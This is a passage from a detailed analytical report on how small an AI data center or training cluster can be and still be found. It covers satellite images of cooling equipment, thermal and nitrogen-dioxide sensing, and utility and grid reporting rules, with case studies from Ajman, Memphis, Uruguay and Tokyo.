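Smaller sites also may not show the full combination of features. A site of a few megawatts can do without its own substation, and a training cluster can do without much backup power. That leaves a hall with some cooling equipment, so analysts have to identify small sites almost entirely by their cooling.

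### Estimating megawatts from fans

Once analysts have found a site, they can estimate its power from its cooling equipment. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, explained in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the group uses power to estimate computing speed and cost. It often has little direct information about power, but cooling is a good clue.

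Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. For each type of equipment, the model predicts how much heat a unit can remove from features visible in a photograph, such as the number of fans, their diameter and the ground area of the unit. A formula then turns heat into electricity:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

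The cooling overhead corrects for the heat from power supplies and lighting. Multiplying the result by the peak PUE gives facility power.

A photograph doesn't show fan speed or water temperature, so a cooling unit's real capacity could be twice the model's prediction or half of it. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. In the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity, the model was almost exactly right. In other cases, the predictions were between 77 and 118 percent of reference values from other evidence, such as an estimate based on the number of chips.

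Those are good results, but Epoch AI adjusted the model using the same reference data, and the largest error was higher before the adjustment. The 77 to 118 percent range therefore shows how well the model fits the sites used to adjust it, and its error on a new site is likely to be larger. The Federation of American Scientists reports a wider range for Colossus 1, giving Epoch AI's estimates as roughly 200 to 500 MW against an expected capacity of 300 MW.

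The model's estimate of 210.5 MW of cooling capacity for the Google building in Omaha matched the permit, but that comparison doesn't test whether cooling capacity indicates the building's load. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists about 79 MW of IT power per building, which would be 95 MW of facility power at a PUE of 1.2. Spare towers, or towers sized for future chips, could explain the gap, though Epoch AI gives no reason on that page. Using the towers' capacity as the building's load would have overstated it by more than a factor of two.

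Mistaking the type of cooling equipment is worse. Chillers need about six times as much fan area per megawatt as cooling towers, so confusing the two could make a 10 MW site look like a 60 MW one. The opposite error is more dangerous for an inspector, since a 60 MW site could pass for 10 MW. The mistaken estimate of 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin was obviously too high for the building, but such an error might be harder to spot at a smaller site.

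### Ajman and Colossus

The Federation of American Scientists checked satellite photographs against company announcements for two large sites. The study's author had worked on Epoch AI's satellite project, so the two groups' methods are not fully independent.

The first site is a data center that Khazna is building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced 20 halls of 5 MW each on 100,000 square meters. A photograph of the site from May 2024 showed two fenced construction yards and some storage units. A free Sentinel-2 image from October 14, 2024 showed the outline of the site and a dark line across the ground. Khazna announced the next day that it had broken ground, which the image supports. A sharper image a month later showed that the line was the start of a paved road.

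The photographs match the next announcement much less closely. On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from April 3 showed unfinished foundations. A structure that may be the steel frame was still not quite complete in August. Khazna might mean something else by "steel structures", according to the study. Its schedule also slipped, from operation by the third quarter of 2025 to completion of a first phase in December 2026.

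So an analyst can use photographs to check a builder's claims month by month, at least for a 100 MW project at a known address. The photographs would have been far less useful to someone who didn't know what Khazna was building. A fenced yard and a new road could have been the start of almost any construction project, and a housing development was going up next door.

The study tried to identify each part of the finished Colossus 1 site and found three substations. An annotated photograph published by the local utility listed one at 8 MW and another, still planned, at 150 MW. The third looked about as big as the second, so the study estimated its capacity at 150 MW too, which is consistent with the utility's later plan to supply another 150 MW. Without the utility's label on the similar substation, an analyst would have had to guess the third one's capacity from size alone.

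Photographs also had consequences in Memphis, where regulators had offered xAI, the site's owner, permits for 15 temporary gas turbines. By April 2025, pictures from a specially commissioned flight showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra ones, and a satellite image from that October showed 12. The study argues that a satellite image could also have revealed the extra turbines, which is probably right for turbines that size.

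#### The skeptics and the reply

According to the Federation of American Scientists, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who produced the 2023 count of the world's data centers, argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. They said the images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or the electricity they use. The federation agrees that the images don't show chips, but replies that they can independently confirm visible equipment and construction progress and support broad estimates of capacity.

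Epoch AI's results suggest that Heim and Pilz were too pessimistic about estimating power, provided the analyst identifies the cooling equipment correctly, but Heim and Pilz still seem right about chips. Huawei's campus at Horinger and Alibaba's at Zhangbei have almost the same IT power, yet their estimated computing speeds differ widely because of judgments about chip types that no photograph could settle. Scher and Thiergart similarly doubt that satellites can distinguish AI data centers from other data centers.

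A more serious limitation for hidden sites is that even very large data centers may be too generic to pick out without prior knowledge of where they are, as the Federation of American Scientists acknowledges about its own method. Its study covers sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, and it warns that smaller ones may sit inside existing commercial or industrial buildings. Converting an existing building, like the former warehouse at Colossus 2, also avoids land clearing, the stage that satellite photographs show best.

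### What the largest public search has missed

Epoch AI runs the most thorough public search for AI data centers. Its estimated coverage of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 15 percent in November 2025 to 45 percent a year later. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* listed 75 sites in early August 2026, and the count is now 96. Some of the added sites are new construction, but others probably existed earlier and had been missed.

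The 45 percent figure is not a detection rate. Epoch AI uses photographs mainly to measure sites it has already heard about, not to scan the globe. It also ranks candidates by size and mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. A site can be missing because nobody has looked for it, because it is too old, or because it can't be found, and the percentage doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

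Detection also depends on the country. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualization that reuses Epoch AI's data, counted 3 Chinese sites among 86 and attributed the low number to what open sources can verify. Chinese data centers are no harder to photograph than American ones, but outsiders lack the permits and local news that would tell them where to look.

Epoch AI says that some data centers will be too obscure to appear in any report, and that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant share of computing capacity. It is expanding its use of satellite images partly for that reason. But 100 MW is ten times the size at which photographs are supposed to stop revealing data centers, so Epoch's database provides little evidence about the smallest site they can detect.

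### A test with four misses

The evidence for the 10 MW figure comes from Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher who built an experimental classifier to identify data centers in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every site above 10 MW and missed every site below. The four sites it missed were 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Clymer's notes describe the smallest as a small university cluster.

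The classifier missed all four sites below 10 MW, but four sites are too few to estimate its success rate precisely. If it detected half of all data centers that size, it would still miss four in a row about one time in sixteen. The result therefore rules out a high success rate below 10 MW, but not a moderate one.

The classifier missed every site below 10 MW, but the largest of these was 3.2 MW, so the sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. The detection limit could be anywhere in that range. A 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP on H100s would need about 6 MW, a size the sample didn't test.

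The perfect score above 10 MW is also hard to interpret, because Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the number of sites behind it. If there were 20, a classifier with a true success rate of 86 percent would still get them all right about one time in twenty. At that rate, it would miss 14 percent of Pilz and Heim's 335 to 1,325 sites above 10 MW, or about 50 to 190 data centers.

Koopmanschap and Barten don't report the classifier's false alarms either, so its success rate means little. A program that labeled every building a data center would also catch every site above 10 MW. The owners of the sampled sites had presumably made no effort to hide them, so the test doesn't show whether the classifier could find a deliberately concealed site. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold rests on this single analysis, that more effort might find smaller facilities, and that intelligence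 agencies may have abilities that open research doesn't reflect.

### Why something should change near 10 MW

Cooling equipment gives a better reason than Clymer's test to expect a change at around this size. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, large cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. Below that, operators tend to use air-cooled chillers, and at about 0.1 MW a cluster fits in a 12-meter container with the same sort of outdoor condensers as ordinary air conditioning.

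In the US Energy Information Administration's 2018 survey of commercial buildings, 43 percent of buildings with more than about 18,500 square meters of floor had a cooling tower, compared with only 3 percent of smaller buildings. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents can fit in about 2,000 square meters, so a bank of cooling towers beside a building that size would be unusual.

| Size of cluster | Likely cooling equipment | Where else the equipment appears in the United States |
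|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Towers: 43% of buildings above 18,500 m², 3% of the rest |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers: 3% of buildings, with 19% of all floor space |
| 100 | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of buildings, with 58% of all floor space |

The argument is broadly sound, but size separates sites with cooling towers from sites with chillers less clearly than the table suggests. Supermicro sells cooling towers as small as 1 MW, while the 147 MW buildings at Abilene use air-cooled chillers, so an analyst who looked only for towers would miss some of the world's largest AI sites.

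The amount of cooling relative to the building's size is probably a better guide than the type of cooling. A 10 MW data center must remove a little over 8 MW of heat, which takes about six chillers of the kind at Abilene, with more than 130 fans in total. An office building with that much cooling would have around 80,000 square meters of floor, whereas the data center might have 1,000 to 3,200. A 1 MW data center needs only one chiller, which would suit an office building of 8,000 square meters. That chiller would still look odd next to a small shed, but it would not stand out on the roof of a mid-size hotel, or of an office building with a cluster in one of its rooms.

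### False alarms in a country-wide search

In a hypothetical search of a million industrial buildings, a program that never missed a data center above 10 MW and wrongly flagged only 1 percent of other buildings would flag about 10,000 by mistake. Pilz and Heim estimate that there are 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide. Even if all of them were in the search area, they would make up only 3 to 12 percent of the flagged buildings.

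Pilz and Heim are only 70 percent confident in that range and say it is probably an undercount, because it leaves out many corporate and Chinese facilities. Doubling the upper figure would raise the share of correct flags to only about 21 percent. For half of the flags to be right, the program would have to mislabel no more than 0.03 to 0.13 percent of ordinary buildings. Nobody seems to have shown an automated search that accurate. The Federation of American Scientists calls automated detection of data centers "primarily conceptual at present", partly because training a program would take so many images.

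A searcher could still narrow down ten thousand false alarms by buying a sharp image of each flagged building and having analysts look for fans, generators and substations. At a few hundred to a few thousand dollars per image, the full set would cost between a few million and a few tens of millions of dollars. At half an hour per building, the work would take about 5,000 hours, or two to three analysts for a year. If the analysts wrongly accepted 1 percent of these buildings, only 100 false alarms would remain. That rate is optimistic, because the buildings that fool the program will tend to be the ones with heavy cooling, which are also the likeliest to fool a person. If the analysts wrongly accepted 10 percent, 1,000 would remain, which might still be manageable.

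Most of the data centers remaining on the list would be legal, so to find a hidden one, the searcher has to remove those that their owners have already declared. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency routinely uses satellite images in its nuclear inspection work, both to check what governments have told it and to plan visits. An AI agreement with a similar register of sites could use photographs in the same way, and Baker and colleagues expect them to be most useful together with inspections of suspect sites.

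The second look no longer works for a 1 MW site. The United States has close to 6 million commercial buildings, and if 3 percent have central chillers, there are about 180,000 buildings to check. Sharper photographs, even from low-flying aircraft, would only show the outside of those buildings in more detail, and a small cluster may use the same model of chiller as a supermarket.

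## How small a data center can heat sensing find?

An infrared image might show that a data center's cooling runs around the clock, while an office building's chillers are mostly off at night. A photograph can't show this. But satellites pick up very little of a data center's heat. The best-documented small case is a site of at most 12 MW in Uruguay, where the servers and their cooling seem to have warmed the site by a third of a degree. Measuring that took satellite images spanning 25 years, and the investigators already knew where the site was. Nobody seems to have used heat to find a previously unknown data center.

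### What a thermal satellite measures

Every surface gives off infrared radiation, and warmer surfaces give off more. Thermal satellites measure this radiation at wavelengths that pass easily through clear air. Because air lets these wavelengths through, it also emits very little at them, so the warm exhaust above a data center is nearly invisible to the sensor. The satellite records the temperature of the roofs, ground and machinery below, which *Satellite-derived Land Surface Temperatures Strongly Mischaracterise Urban Heat Hazard* (2025) distinguishes from the air temperature that people feel.

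Each pixel also shows an average temperature. If a tenth of a pixel is 20 °C warmer than the rest, the whole pixel reads 2 °C warmer, and the image doesn't show where in the pixel the heat came from. *Urban Heat MiniCubes* (2026) notes that clouds weaken the signal, so a cloudy pixel reads cooler than the ground is.

Heat sensing works much better for hotter sources. A poster from HAQAST, a NASA applied-science team, describes a system that monitors more than 20,000 gas flares and other infrared sources every night. Flares burn at well over 1,000 °C, so they stand out even when they fill a tiny part of a pixel. The air leaving a data center's condensers is only 8 to 14 °C warmer than the surrounding air, according to ASU News' *Turning down the heat from data centers*.

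### The signal from 1, 10 and 100 MW

A megawatt of heat needs about 30 square meters of dry cooler. Exhaust air warms the fans and grilles on top, and a rough estimate can assume they are about 13 °C warmer than their surroundings. The writer Andy Masley uses a heat loss of 12.5 watts per square meter for each degree of warming. At that rate, the warm surfaces give off about 5 kW, or 0.5 percent of the megawatt, and the rest leaves in the air.

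A pixel then warms by 13 °C times the fraction of the pixel that the warm area covers. The table assumes that all of a site's cooling equipment falls in one pixel, except for SatVu, whose pixels are smaller than the equipment.

| Sensor | Pixel width | How often it passes | 1 MW | 10 MW | 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MODIS | 1 km | At least daily in most places | 0.0004 °C | 0.004 °C | 0.04 °C |
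| Landsat | 100 m | Every 16 days per satellite | 0.04 °C | 0.4 °C | Up to 4 °C |
| ECOSTRESS | 70 m | Every few days, at varying hours | 0.08 °C | 0.8 °C | Up to 8 °C |
| SatVu | 3.5 m | To order | 13 °C in 2 pixels | 13 °C in 24 pixels | 13 °C in 240 pixels |

MODIS is a NASA instrument that monitors the whole planet, and Landsat is a US government series of satellites for mapping land. NASA operates ECOSTRESS from the International Space Station, so it covers only latitudes between 52° north and 52° south. NASA also lists permanent gaps in the early ECOSTRESS data. SatVu is a British company that sells thermal images.

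The 100 MW figures for Landsat and ECOSTRESS are upper limits because a site that large usually spreads its cooling over several pixels. Cooling towers would give a weaker signal than dry coolers because their fan area is smaller.

During the day, solar heating is a bigger obstacle to detection than the weakness of the signal. Masley puts building surfaces at 20 to 35 °C hotter than grass on a sunny day. A compact 10 MW data center has about 1,300 square meters of roof. If that roof were 20 °C hotter than the grass, it would warm a Landsat pixel by 2.6 °C, more than six times the 0.4 °C from the cooling equipment. An empty warehouse of the same size would warm the pixel by the same 2.6 °C.

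*HeatMat* (2026) gives Landsat's accuracy as about 3 °C. The error in the temperature difference between neighboring pixels is smaller, because haze and calibration faults affect them alike. Averaging many images also helps, but a training run may not last long enough to collect enough of them. Two Landsat satellites would pass over a site about 11 times in 90 days. Suppose clouds spoil half of those passes, and the difference between the site and its surroundings varies by 1 °C from one pass to the next. The average would be uncertain by about 0.4 °C, as large as the signal from 10 MW.

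By this estimate, heat from the 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP on H100s, which needs about 6 MW, would be indistinguishable from noise. The 10^26 run needs about 61 MW and could warm a pixel by up to 2.4 °C. An analyst might notice this warming at a known site with several years of earlier images for comparison.

### A third of a degree in Uruguay

Amenaza Roboto, a Uruguayan journalism project, tested how much server heat Landsat can detect at a data center in the small city of Pando. The state telecommunications company, Antel, owns the data center, which has operated since 2016. It has a capacity of 12 MW, but it never ran at full capacity during the study, and one of its four server rooms was empty when the journalists visited. The Pulitzer Center, which published the investigation, says the analysis covered 32,861 temperature readings over 25 years.

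The study compared the years before construction, 2000 to 2013, with the years of operation, 2017 to 2025. The controls were two nearby industrial buildings without industrial cooling, a post office depot and a textile warehouse. The statistical model also accounted for vegetation, built-up surface, distance from the building and time.

After the data center opened, its site was 2.1 °C warmer than the surrounding area. The model attributed about 0.2 °C of this to a background trend. Of the remaining 1.9 °C, it attributed 83 percent to replacing plants with a building and pavement, and 17 percent, or 0.32 °C, to the servers and their cooling.

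This fits the rough estimate well. If all the equipment fell in one Landsat pixel, 0.32 °C would correspond to 8 MW, a plausible load for a 12 MW site with an empty room. The match is partly luck, though, because the site doesn't line up exactly with one pixel.

Amenaza Roboto puts the probability of a chance result at less than one in a billion, which is probably too low. The model used 32,861 readings, but two Landsat satellites would have passed only about 1,050 times over the 23 years compared, so each image must have supplied 30 or more readings on average. Readings from the same image share weather and sensor errors. Standard processing also divides each 100-meter pixel into 30-meter pixels, whose values largely repeat one another. If the model treated all the readings as independent, the stated probability is far too low.

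Relying on two warehouses as controls is a more basic limitation. If Antel's roof absorbs more sunlight than theirs, the model could mistake some of that warmth for server heat. Temperatures around the buildings are some evidence against this, because they fell steadily with distance from the warehouses but stayed almost level for the first 150 meters from the data center. The investigators think the wind spreads warm exhaust over the surrounding ground. That is reasonable, although 150 meters is only one or two Landsat pixels.

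The investigators already knew the address and the opening date, and they could choose suitable buildings for comparison. Without that information, someone scanning the country for unexplained warm spots would have found a 2.1 °C rise, though any new warehouse with a parking lot could have caused most of it. The 0.32 °C from operation is small enough to get lost in the differences between roofs.

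A single image also doesn't separate server heat from the warmth of a large roof in the sun. This limitation applies to the Landsat image in the HAQAST poster, which shows a data center in Atlanta visibly warmer than its surroundings. The poster presents the image as a help in understanding the heat the site gives off.

A larger test may soon be possible at a data center Google is finishing 11 km from the Antel site. It will draw about 64 MW on average. If its heat spread over the same area as Antel's, the warming from operation might reach 2 °C or more. The warming will probably be less, because a larger site spreads its equipment over more pixels.

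### Two degrees around thousands of sites

*The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio' and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study that has not been peer reviewed, seemed to find far stronger warming. It combined MODIS temperatures from 2004 to 2024 with the locations of 8,472 data centers outside dense cities, and compared the temperature at each site after the data center started operating with the average over the preceding years. The surface was 2.07 °C warmer on average, ranging from 0.3 to 9.1 °C. The paper reported warming of 1 °C as far as 4.5 km away and some effect out to 10 km.

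If server heat caused this warming, satellites could find data centers fairly easily. A small site would produce a warm patch several kilometers wide, and an instrument that covers the whole world every day or two could detect it.

Masley objects that the study mostly measured roofs and paving. The study used MODIS data with 500-meter pixels, each covering 250,000 square meters. If construction replaced 25,000 square meters of grass with surfaces 20 °C hotter, the pixel's average would rise by 2 °C even with no servers running. The study had no control group of warehouses or shops to rule this out. Roads, housing and other businesses are also often built near data centers, which could explain a gradual decline in warming over several kilometers.

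Masley also checks whether a data center gives off enough heat to explain the warming the study found. He spreads the output of a 100 MW site over a circle with a radius of 1.6 km, which gives 12.5 watts per square meter. Even if all of that heat went into the ground, the warming would be less than the 1.5 °C the study found at that distance. He considers it generous to assume that 2 to 5 percent of the heat reaches the ground, which would warm it by 0.02 to 0.05 °C.

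The shortfall is even larger for the sites in the study. At Masley's rate of heat loss, warming all the land within 4.5 km by 1 °C would take about 800 MW, even if the wind carried none of the heat away. Most of the data centers in the sample draw only around 10 to 20 MW, according to Judge's Uptime Institute analysis, *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect* (2026). Judge also thinks roofs and parking lots are enough to explain the result.

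The average temperature jumps in the month when a data center starts operating, which doesn't fit Masley's explanation well, because construction should warm the site gradually as roofs and paving go in. Masley admits that this puzzles him. Server heat doesn't explain the jump either, because operators usually fill a data center over months or years. The database's opening dates may be unreliable, but nobody has shown that this is the cause.

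Marinoni and his colleagues don't seem to have published a point-by-point reply. In TecnoAndroid's *Data center e IA scaldano il suolo*, Marinoni defends the result as systematic, not an anomaly at a single site. Paddison (2026), in *Scientists have found an alarming environmental impact of vast data centers*, reports that the team chose sites away from dense cities and filtered out seasons, global warming and other influences. None of this answers the objection, because new roofs would also have a consistent effect across thousands of sites, and avoiding cities does not remove the data center's own building from the pixel.

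A peer-reviewed study published in November 2026 gives the best evidence so far against the server-heat explanation. Jiawei Jing and colleagues examined 13 years of thermal images of 12 data centers near Tokyo and compared them with control sites (Harper, 2026, *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres*). At night, when server heat should be easiest to see, the temperature directly over the buildings barely changed. Around clusters several kilometers wide, it rose by less than 0.3 °C. The researchers calculated that warming on the scale Marinoni's team reported would take 6 to 43 times more heat than the facilities can release.

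By day, the Japanese sites became 1.8 to 2.2 °C cooler after opening, because their modern roofs reflected more sunlight than the fields they replaced. Masley's assumption that buildings are hotter than the land they replace therefore doesn't hold everywhere. In drier and more continental climates, the team found that night warming began during construction, before anyone had installed servers. Jing works for the Makuhari Development Corporation, which may have a commercial interest in the subject, so independent confirmation would be valuable. Still, the heat calculation supports the same conclusion as Masley's, and the 2 °C figure is not good evidence that satellites can detect server heat.

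### Warm air downwind

The missing heat is in the air, where people on the ground can measure it. Researchers at Arizona State University attached temperature sensors to cars and drove around four data centers in the Phoenix area between June and October 2025. The sites ranged from a 36 MW building to a 169 MW campus, and all used mainly air-based cooling. With several cars, the team could measure upwind and downwind temperatures at the same time.

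ASU News reports that the downwind air was 0.7 to 0.9 °C warmer on average and up to 2.2 °C warmer at times. The warming was measurable up to about 500 meters from a site's edge. These results agree fairly well with the Tokyo study, which allows for air warming of less than 1 °C within a few hundred meters of cooling vents in dry climates.

Anyone who can drive within 500 meters of a building can probably also see its chillers and hear its fans. Searching a country by measuring heat at that range would mean driving past every candidate building. The measurement could still help an inspector who isn't allowed through the gate, since it indicates that the cooling system is releasing heat at that moment. But the smallest site in the study was 36 MW, and a parked truck or a change of wind could easily hide the signal from a site of a few megawatts.

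### Exhaust from a gas plant

Some AI sites have their own power plants, and burning gas produces nitrogen dioxide as well as heat. A NASA instrument called TEMPO measures nitrogen dioxide in the air from the sunlight the pollutant absorbs. It covers the contiguous United States every hour in daylight, with pixels of 2 by 4.5 km. Gauld and colleagues used TEMPO to detect the exhaust of the gas plant serving Colossus 2.

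Because a single pass was not enough, the researchers averaged two weeks of cloud-free images at a time, rotating each image to a common wind direction so that the plumes lined up. Then they subtracted the usual pollution from Memphis, which they knew from the months before the plant started. They calibrated the method against monitors at seven US power plants and found that its raw estimates were too low by a factor of about 1.8, so they scaled up the Colossus 2 figures to match.

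The plant's corrected emissions of nitrogen oxides were about 530 kg per hour in December 2025 and averaged 870 kg per hour after February 2026. The later average was roughly 19 times the 47 kg per hour expected under the permit for the plant's permanent turbines. The method could not have detected emissions of 47 kg per hour.

Gauld and colleagues don't give a detection floor in megawatts, but a rough one can be calculated from their figures. The uncertainty in the December estimate was 220 kg per hour, so a plume might need to reach about twice that, 440 kg per hour, to stand out clearly. They estimate that each megawatt of turbines without pollution controls emitted about 0.93 kg per hour, which puts the floor at around 470 MW of installed turbines. The floor would be far higher for turbines with controls. A site that buys its electricity from the grid produces no such plume.

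The method also depended on knowing where the plant was and when it started. A search for unexplained plumes would first find ordinary power plants, factories and busy roads. TEMPO is much better suited to showing whether the turbines at a known AI site are running, and roughly how hard.

### Images sharp enough to show cooling units

Smaller pixels avoid much of the averaging that hides data centers from Landsat. In December 2025, SatVu (2025) released a thermal image with 3.5-meter resolution of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. The company says rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards each show distinct heat patterns that reveal which parts of the site are active.

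The claim is physically plausible because, at 3.5-meter resolution, the cooling equipment for 1 MW fills two or three pixels, so the sensor can record roughly the equipment's real temperature. But SatVu was advertising its own product, and its announcement includes no temperatures, error rates or comparison with the site's electricity use. It also omits when the satellite took the image, which matters because the company describes the product as near-real-time. To test the claim independently, researchers could photograph several sites at known loads and ask analysts who don't know the loads to tell the busy sites from the idle ones.

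Rockdale is also an easy case. SatVu calls it one of the largest data centers in the United States, so its image is little help in estimating the smallest site the method could find. By the same rough estimate, a single GB200 rack, enough for the 10^24 run in 8-bit arithmetic, might warm one SatVu pixel by about 5 °C if its heat left through a dry cooler on the roof. The sensor might well detect that, but an analyst could hardly distinguish it from the heat of a restaurant's air conditioning. With better resolution, the main difficulty in finding small sites becomes identifying the source of the heat rather than measuring it.

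Temperature alone also can't distinguish a bitcoin mine from an AI cluster. TecnoAndroid quotes Marinoni comparing a 30 MW data center's power use to that of a medium-sized steelworks.

### Whether a known site is running

Thermal images taken on winter nights could still help narrow a search. An analyst with a list of buildings that have large cooling plants could discard those whose equipment is cold when offices are closed. Cold-storage warehouses, chip factories and legal data centers would remain, and nobody seems to have measured how much this would shorten the list.

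Heat sensing is more useful once an analyst knows where a site is. A photograph shows how much cooling is installed, and a thermal image can show how much of it is running. Infrared drone video has already shown this for the tents at Meta's Prometheus campus. At OpenAI's Abilene site, Epoch AI only assumes that two of the buildings are finished. Together they should draw almost 300 MW, so a sharp thermal image of the chillers at night could show whether they are running.

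The same check would be harder at Amazon's New Carlisle campus. If the warm air there leaves through the walls, a satellite looking straight down would see mostly roof.

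## At what size does a load show up in utility and grid records?

Electric utilities meter every customer, so their records include clusters far too small for a satellite to recognize. But a single rack of GB200 chips may appear only as part of a building's monthly bill, and grid operators usually plan for a project individually only if it needs tens of megawatts. Foreign governments can see very little of this information, whatever the cluster's size.

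### From a meter to a forecast

The size of each step depends mostly on voltage. A three-phase supply can deliver power equal to about 1.73 times its voltage times its current. At 480 volts, a common supply for larger buildings in the United States, 400 amperes deliver about 330 kW. A local line at 12,470 volts carrying 600 amperes can deliver about 13 MW. Bigger loads need higher voltages because a larger current would overheat the wires, and each higher voltage requires equipment that someone has to design, approve and pay for.

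| Facility power | Usual supply | Record it adds | Who holds the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 0.3 MW | Existing supply of a mid-size building | Meter readings and a bill | Local utility |
| 0.3 to 3 MW | New transformer and heavier cables | Request for a service upgrade | Local utility |
| 3 to 15 MW | Much or all of a local line | Check of the line's spare capacity | Local utility |
| Above about 15 MW | High-voltage line and a substation | Engineering study | Utility and owner of the high-voltage network |
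| Above 20 to 75 MW, depending on the rules | The same | Large-load application and an entry in the forecast | Grid operator |

These are rough engineering figures for the United States, and local conditions matter a great deal. A rural line might be unable to carry another 2 MW, while a city substation that once served a factory might have 20 MW of unused capacity.

The 90-day run of 10^24 FLOP needs 160 kW on GB200s in 8-bit arithmetic, or about 190 amperes at 480 volts. A building with that much spare capacity would need no new connection. On H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, the same run needs 610 kW and over 700 amperes, so the owner of a mid-size building would probably have to ask for an upgrade. The 10^25 run on H100s would use about half the capacity of a local line, and the utility would certainly check whether the line could carry the load. The 10^26 run, at 61 MW, needs a high-voltage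 connection.

At that size, engineers add the proposed load to a computer model of the whole surrounding network, test what happens when a line or power plant fails, and list the equipment needed to prevent overloads. In its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) describes how it thinks the process should work in PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states. FERC suggests that applicants pay a non-refundable fee, describe the load's characteristics and disclose any similar requests they have made elsewhere. It would allow 60 to 90 days for the study. PJM has since proposed a single one-year review that covers new power plants as well as large loads (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026).

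An approved project then goes into the forecast. PJM expects its peak load to grow by 32,000 MW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers responsible for 30,000 MW of that. The 10^26 run on H100s would be 0.2 percent of the data-center growth, too little for a reader to find in the published total, though a PJM planner with the list of individual projects could find it easily.

### What the law requires

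A utility knows about every customer it connects. Reporting thresholds determine only which customers it must treat differently or report to someone else. In the United States, most of the new thresholds are high because they are meant to protect the grid from sudden large loads.

Texas has the highest threshold considered here. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, passed in 2025, covers new or expanded connections that would take a single site above 75 MW, though the state's utility commission may set a lower threshold. The customer must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, prove that it controls the land, and tell the utility if it has a similar request pending elsewhere in Texas. Once connected, it must describe any backup generators that can supply at least half of its demand. The utility passes much of this information to ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid. Customer-specific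 information that ERCOT obtains for planning is exempt from the state's public-records law.

Two of the law's provisions apply to loads below 75 MW. One requires rules for including forecast large loads "of any peak demand" in ERCOT's planning models. The other requires any customer that connects at transmission voltage after 2025, with a few exceptions, to have equipment that lets the utility cut its load in an emergency.

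The often-quoted federal figure of 20 MW comes from a proposal that the US Energy Secretary sent to FERC in October 2025. Companies and state agencies that commented on the proposal asked for figures between 20 and 100 MW. FERC did not turn it into a national rule. In June 2026 it ordered six regional grid operators to justify or change their procedures, and Mondaq's *FERC Issues Landmark Show Cause Orders On Large Load Interconnection* explains that each region may define a large load for itself. For PJM, FERC suggested 50 MW or more at a single site connected above 69 kilovolts, so 50 MW is a reasonable starting point for estimating what US grid operators will soon know.

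The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, has chosen the same threshold. It issued an alert in September 2025 on how utilities should study and connect large loads, then a review of gaps in its own standards in March 2026. According to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news summary, NERC has now asked FERC to approve standards for computing loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more. The summary also reports that FERC has approved a requirement for utilities to enter customers of 50 MW or more in a register of large loads, and that the requirement covers PJM.

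#### The surveys that start lower

Governments that want to know how much energy data centers use have set much lower thresholds. In March 2026 the US Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, began three pilot surveys. It identified 196 companies with data centers in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, and asked each to report voluntarily on at least one site (EIA, 2026). The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out that the pilots would cover only a fraction of US data centers, and published a letter in which the agency said it planned a mandatory survey.

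On November 27, 2026, the U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA) proposed an annual survey, starting in 2027, of data centers with a design capacity of 1 MW or more. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) puts the number of filers at about 1,400. The definition includes a campus whose buildings share power and cooling. It also includes a clearly separate part of a larger building, so a company would have to report a 1 MW cluster on one floor of an office block.

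The public can comment until January 26, 2027, and the proposal may be changed or dropped. Kearney recounts that the agency tried to survey cryptocurrency miners in 2024 under emergency powers, but stopped after two mining companies sued, calling the survey rushed and invasive. This time it is following the ordinary procedure, which should make the survey harder to challenge.

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires operators of data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT power to report floor area, energy and water use, data traffic and other figures every year. Germany's Energy Efficiency Act, as passed in 2023, sets a lower threshold of 300 kW of connected load. The directive exempts data centers that serve only defense or civil protection, which is a serious gap for detecting secret government projects.

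China's 2023 rules require a separate energy-saving review before construction for investment projects that will use at least 5 million kilowatt-hours a year, which is a steady load of 0.57 MW. The Chinese authorities could therefore know about quite small clusters, but other countries would depend on them to share that information.

| Rule | Status | Threshold | Who receives the information | What outsiders can see |
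|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas SB 6 | Law | Above 75 MW at one site | Utility, ERCOT, state commission | Very little about individual customers |
| FERC's order to PJM | Suggested definition | 50 MW, above 69 kV | Transmission owner, PJM | Possibly the cost of grid upgrades |
| NERC standards | Awaiting FERC's approval | 50 MW, at 100 kV or more | Grid operators and regulators | The standards themselves |
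| US Energy Secretary's proposal | Not adopted as a national rule | Above 20 MW | None yet | None |
| US data-center survey | Proposed | 1 MW design capacity | Energy Information Administration | Depends on the final terms |
| China's energy review | In force since 2023 | 5 million kWh a year (0.57 MW on average) | Government reviewers | Varies by locality |
| EU directive | In force | 500 kW of IT power | National authorities, EU database | Totals, and site data that are not trade secrets |
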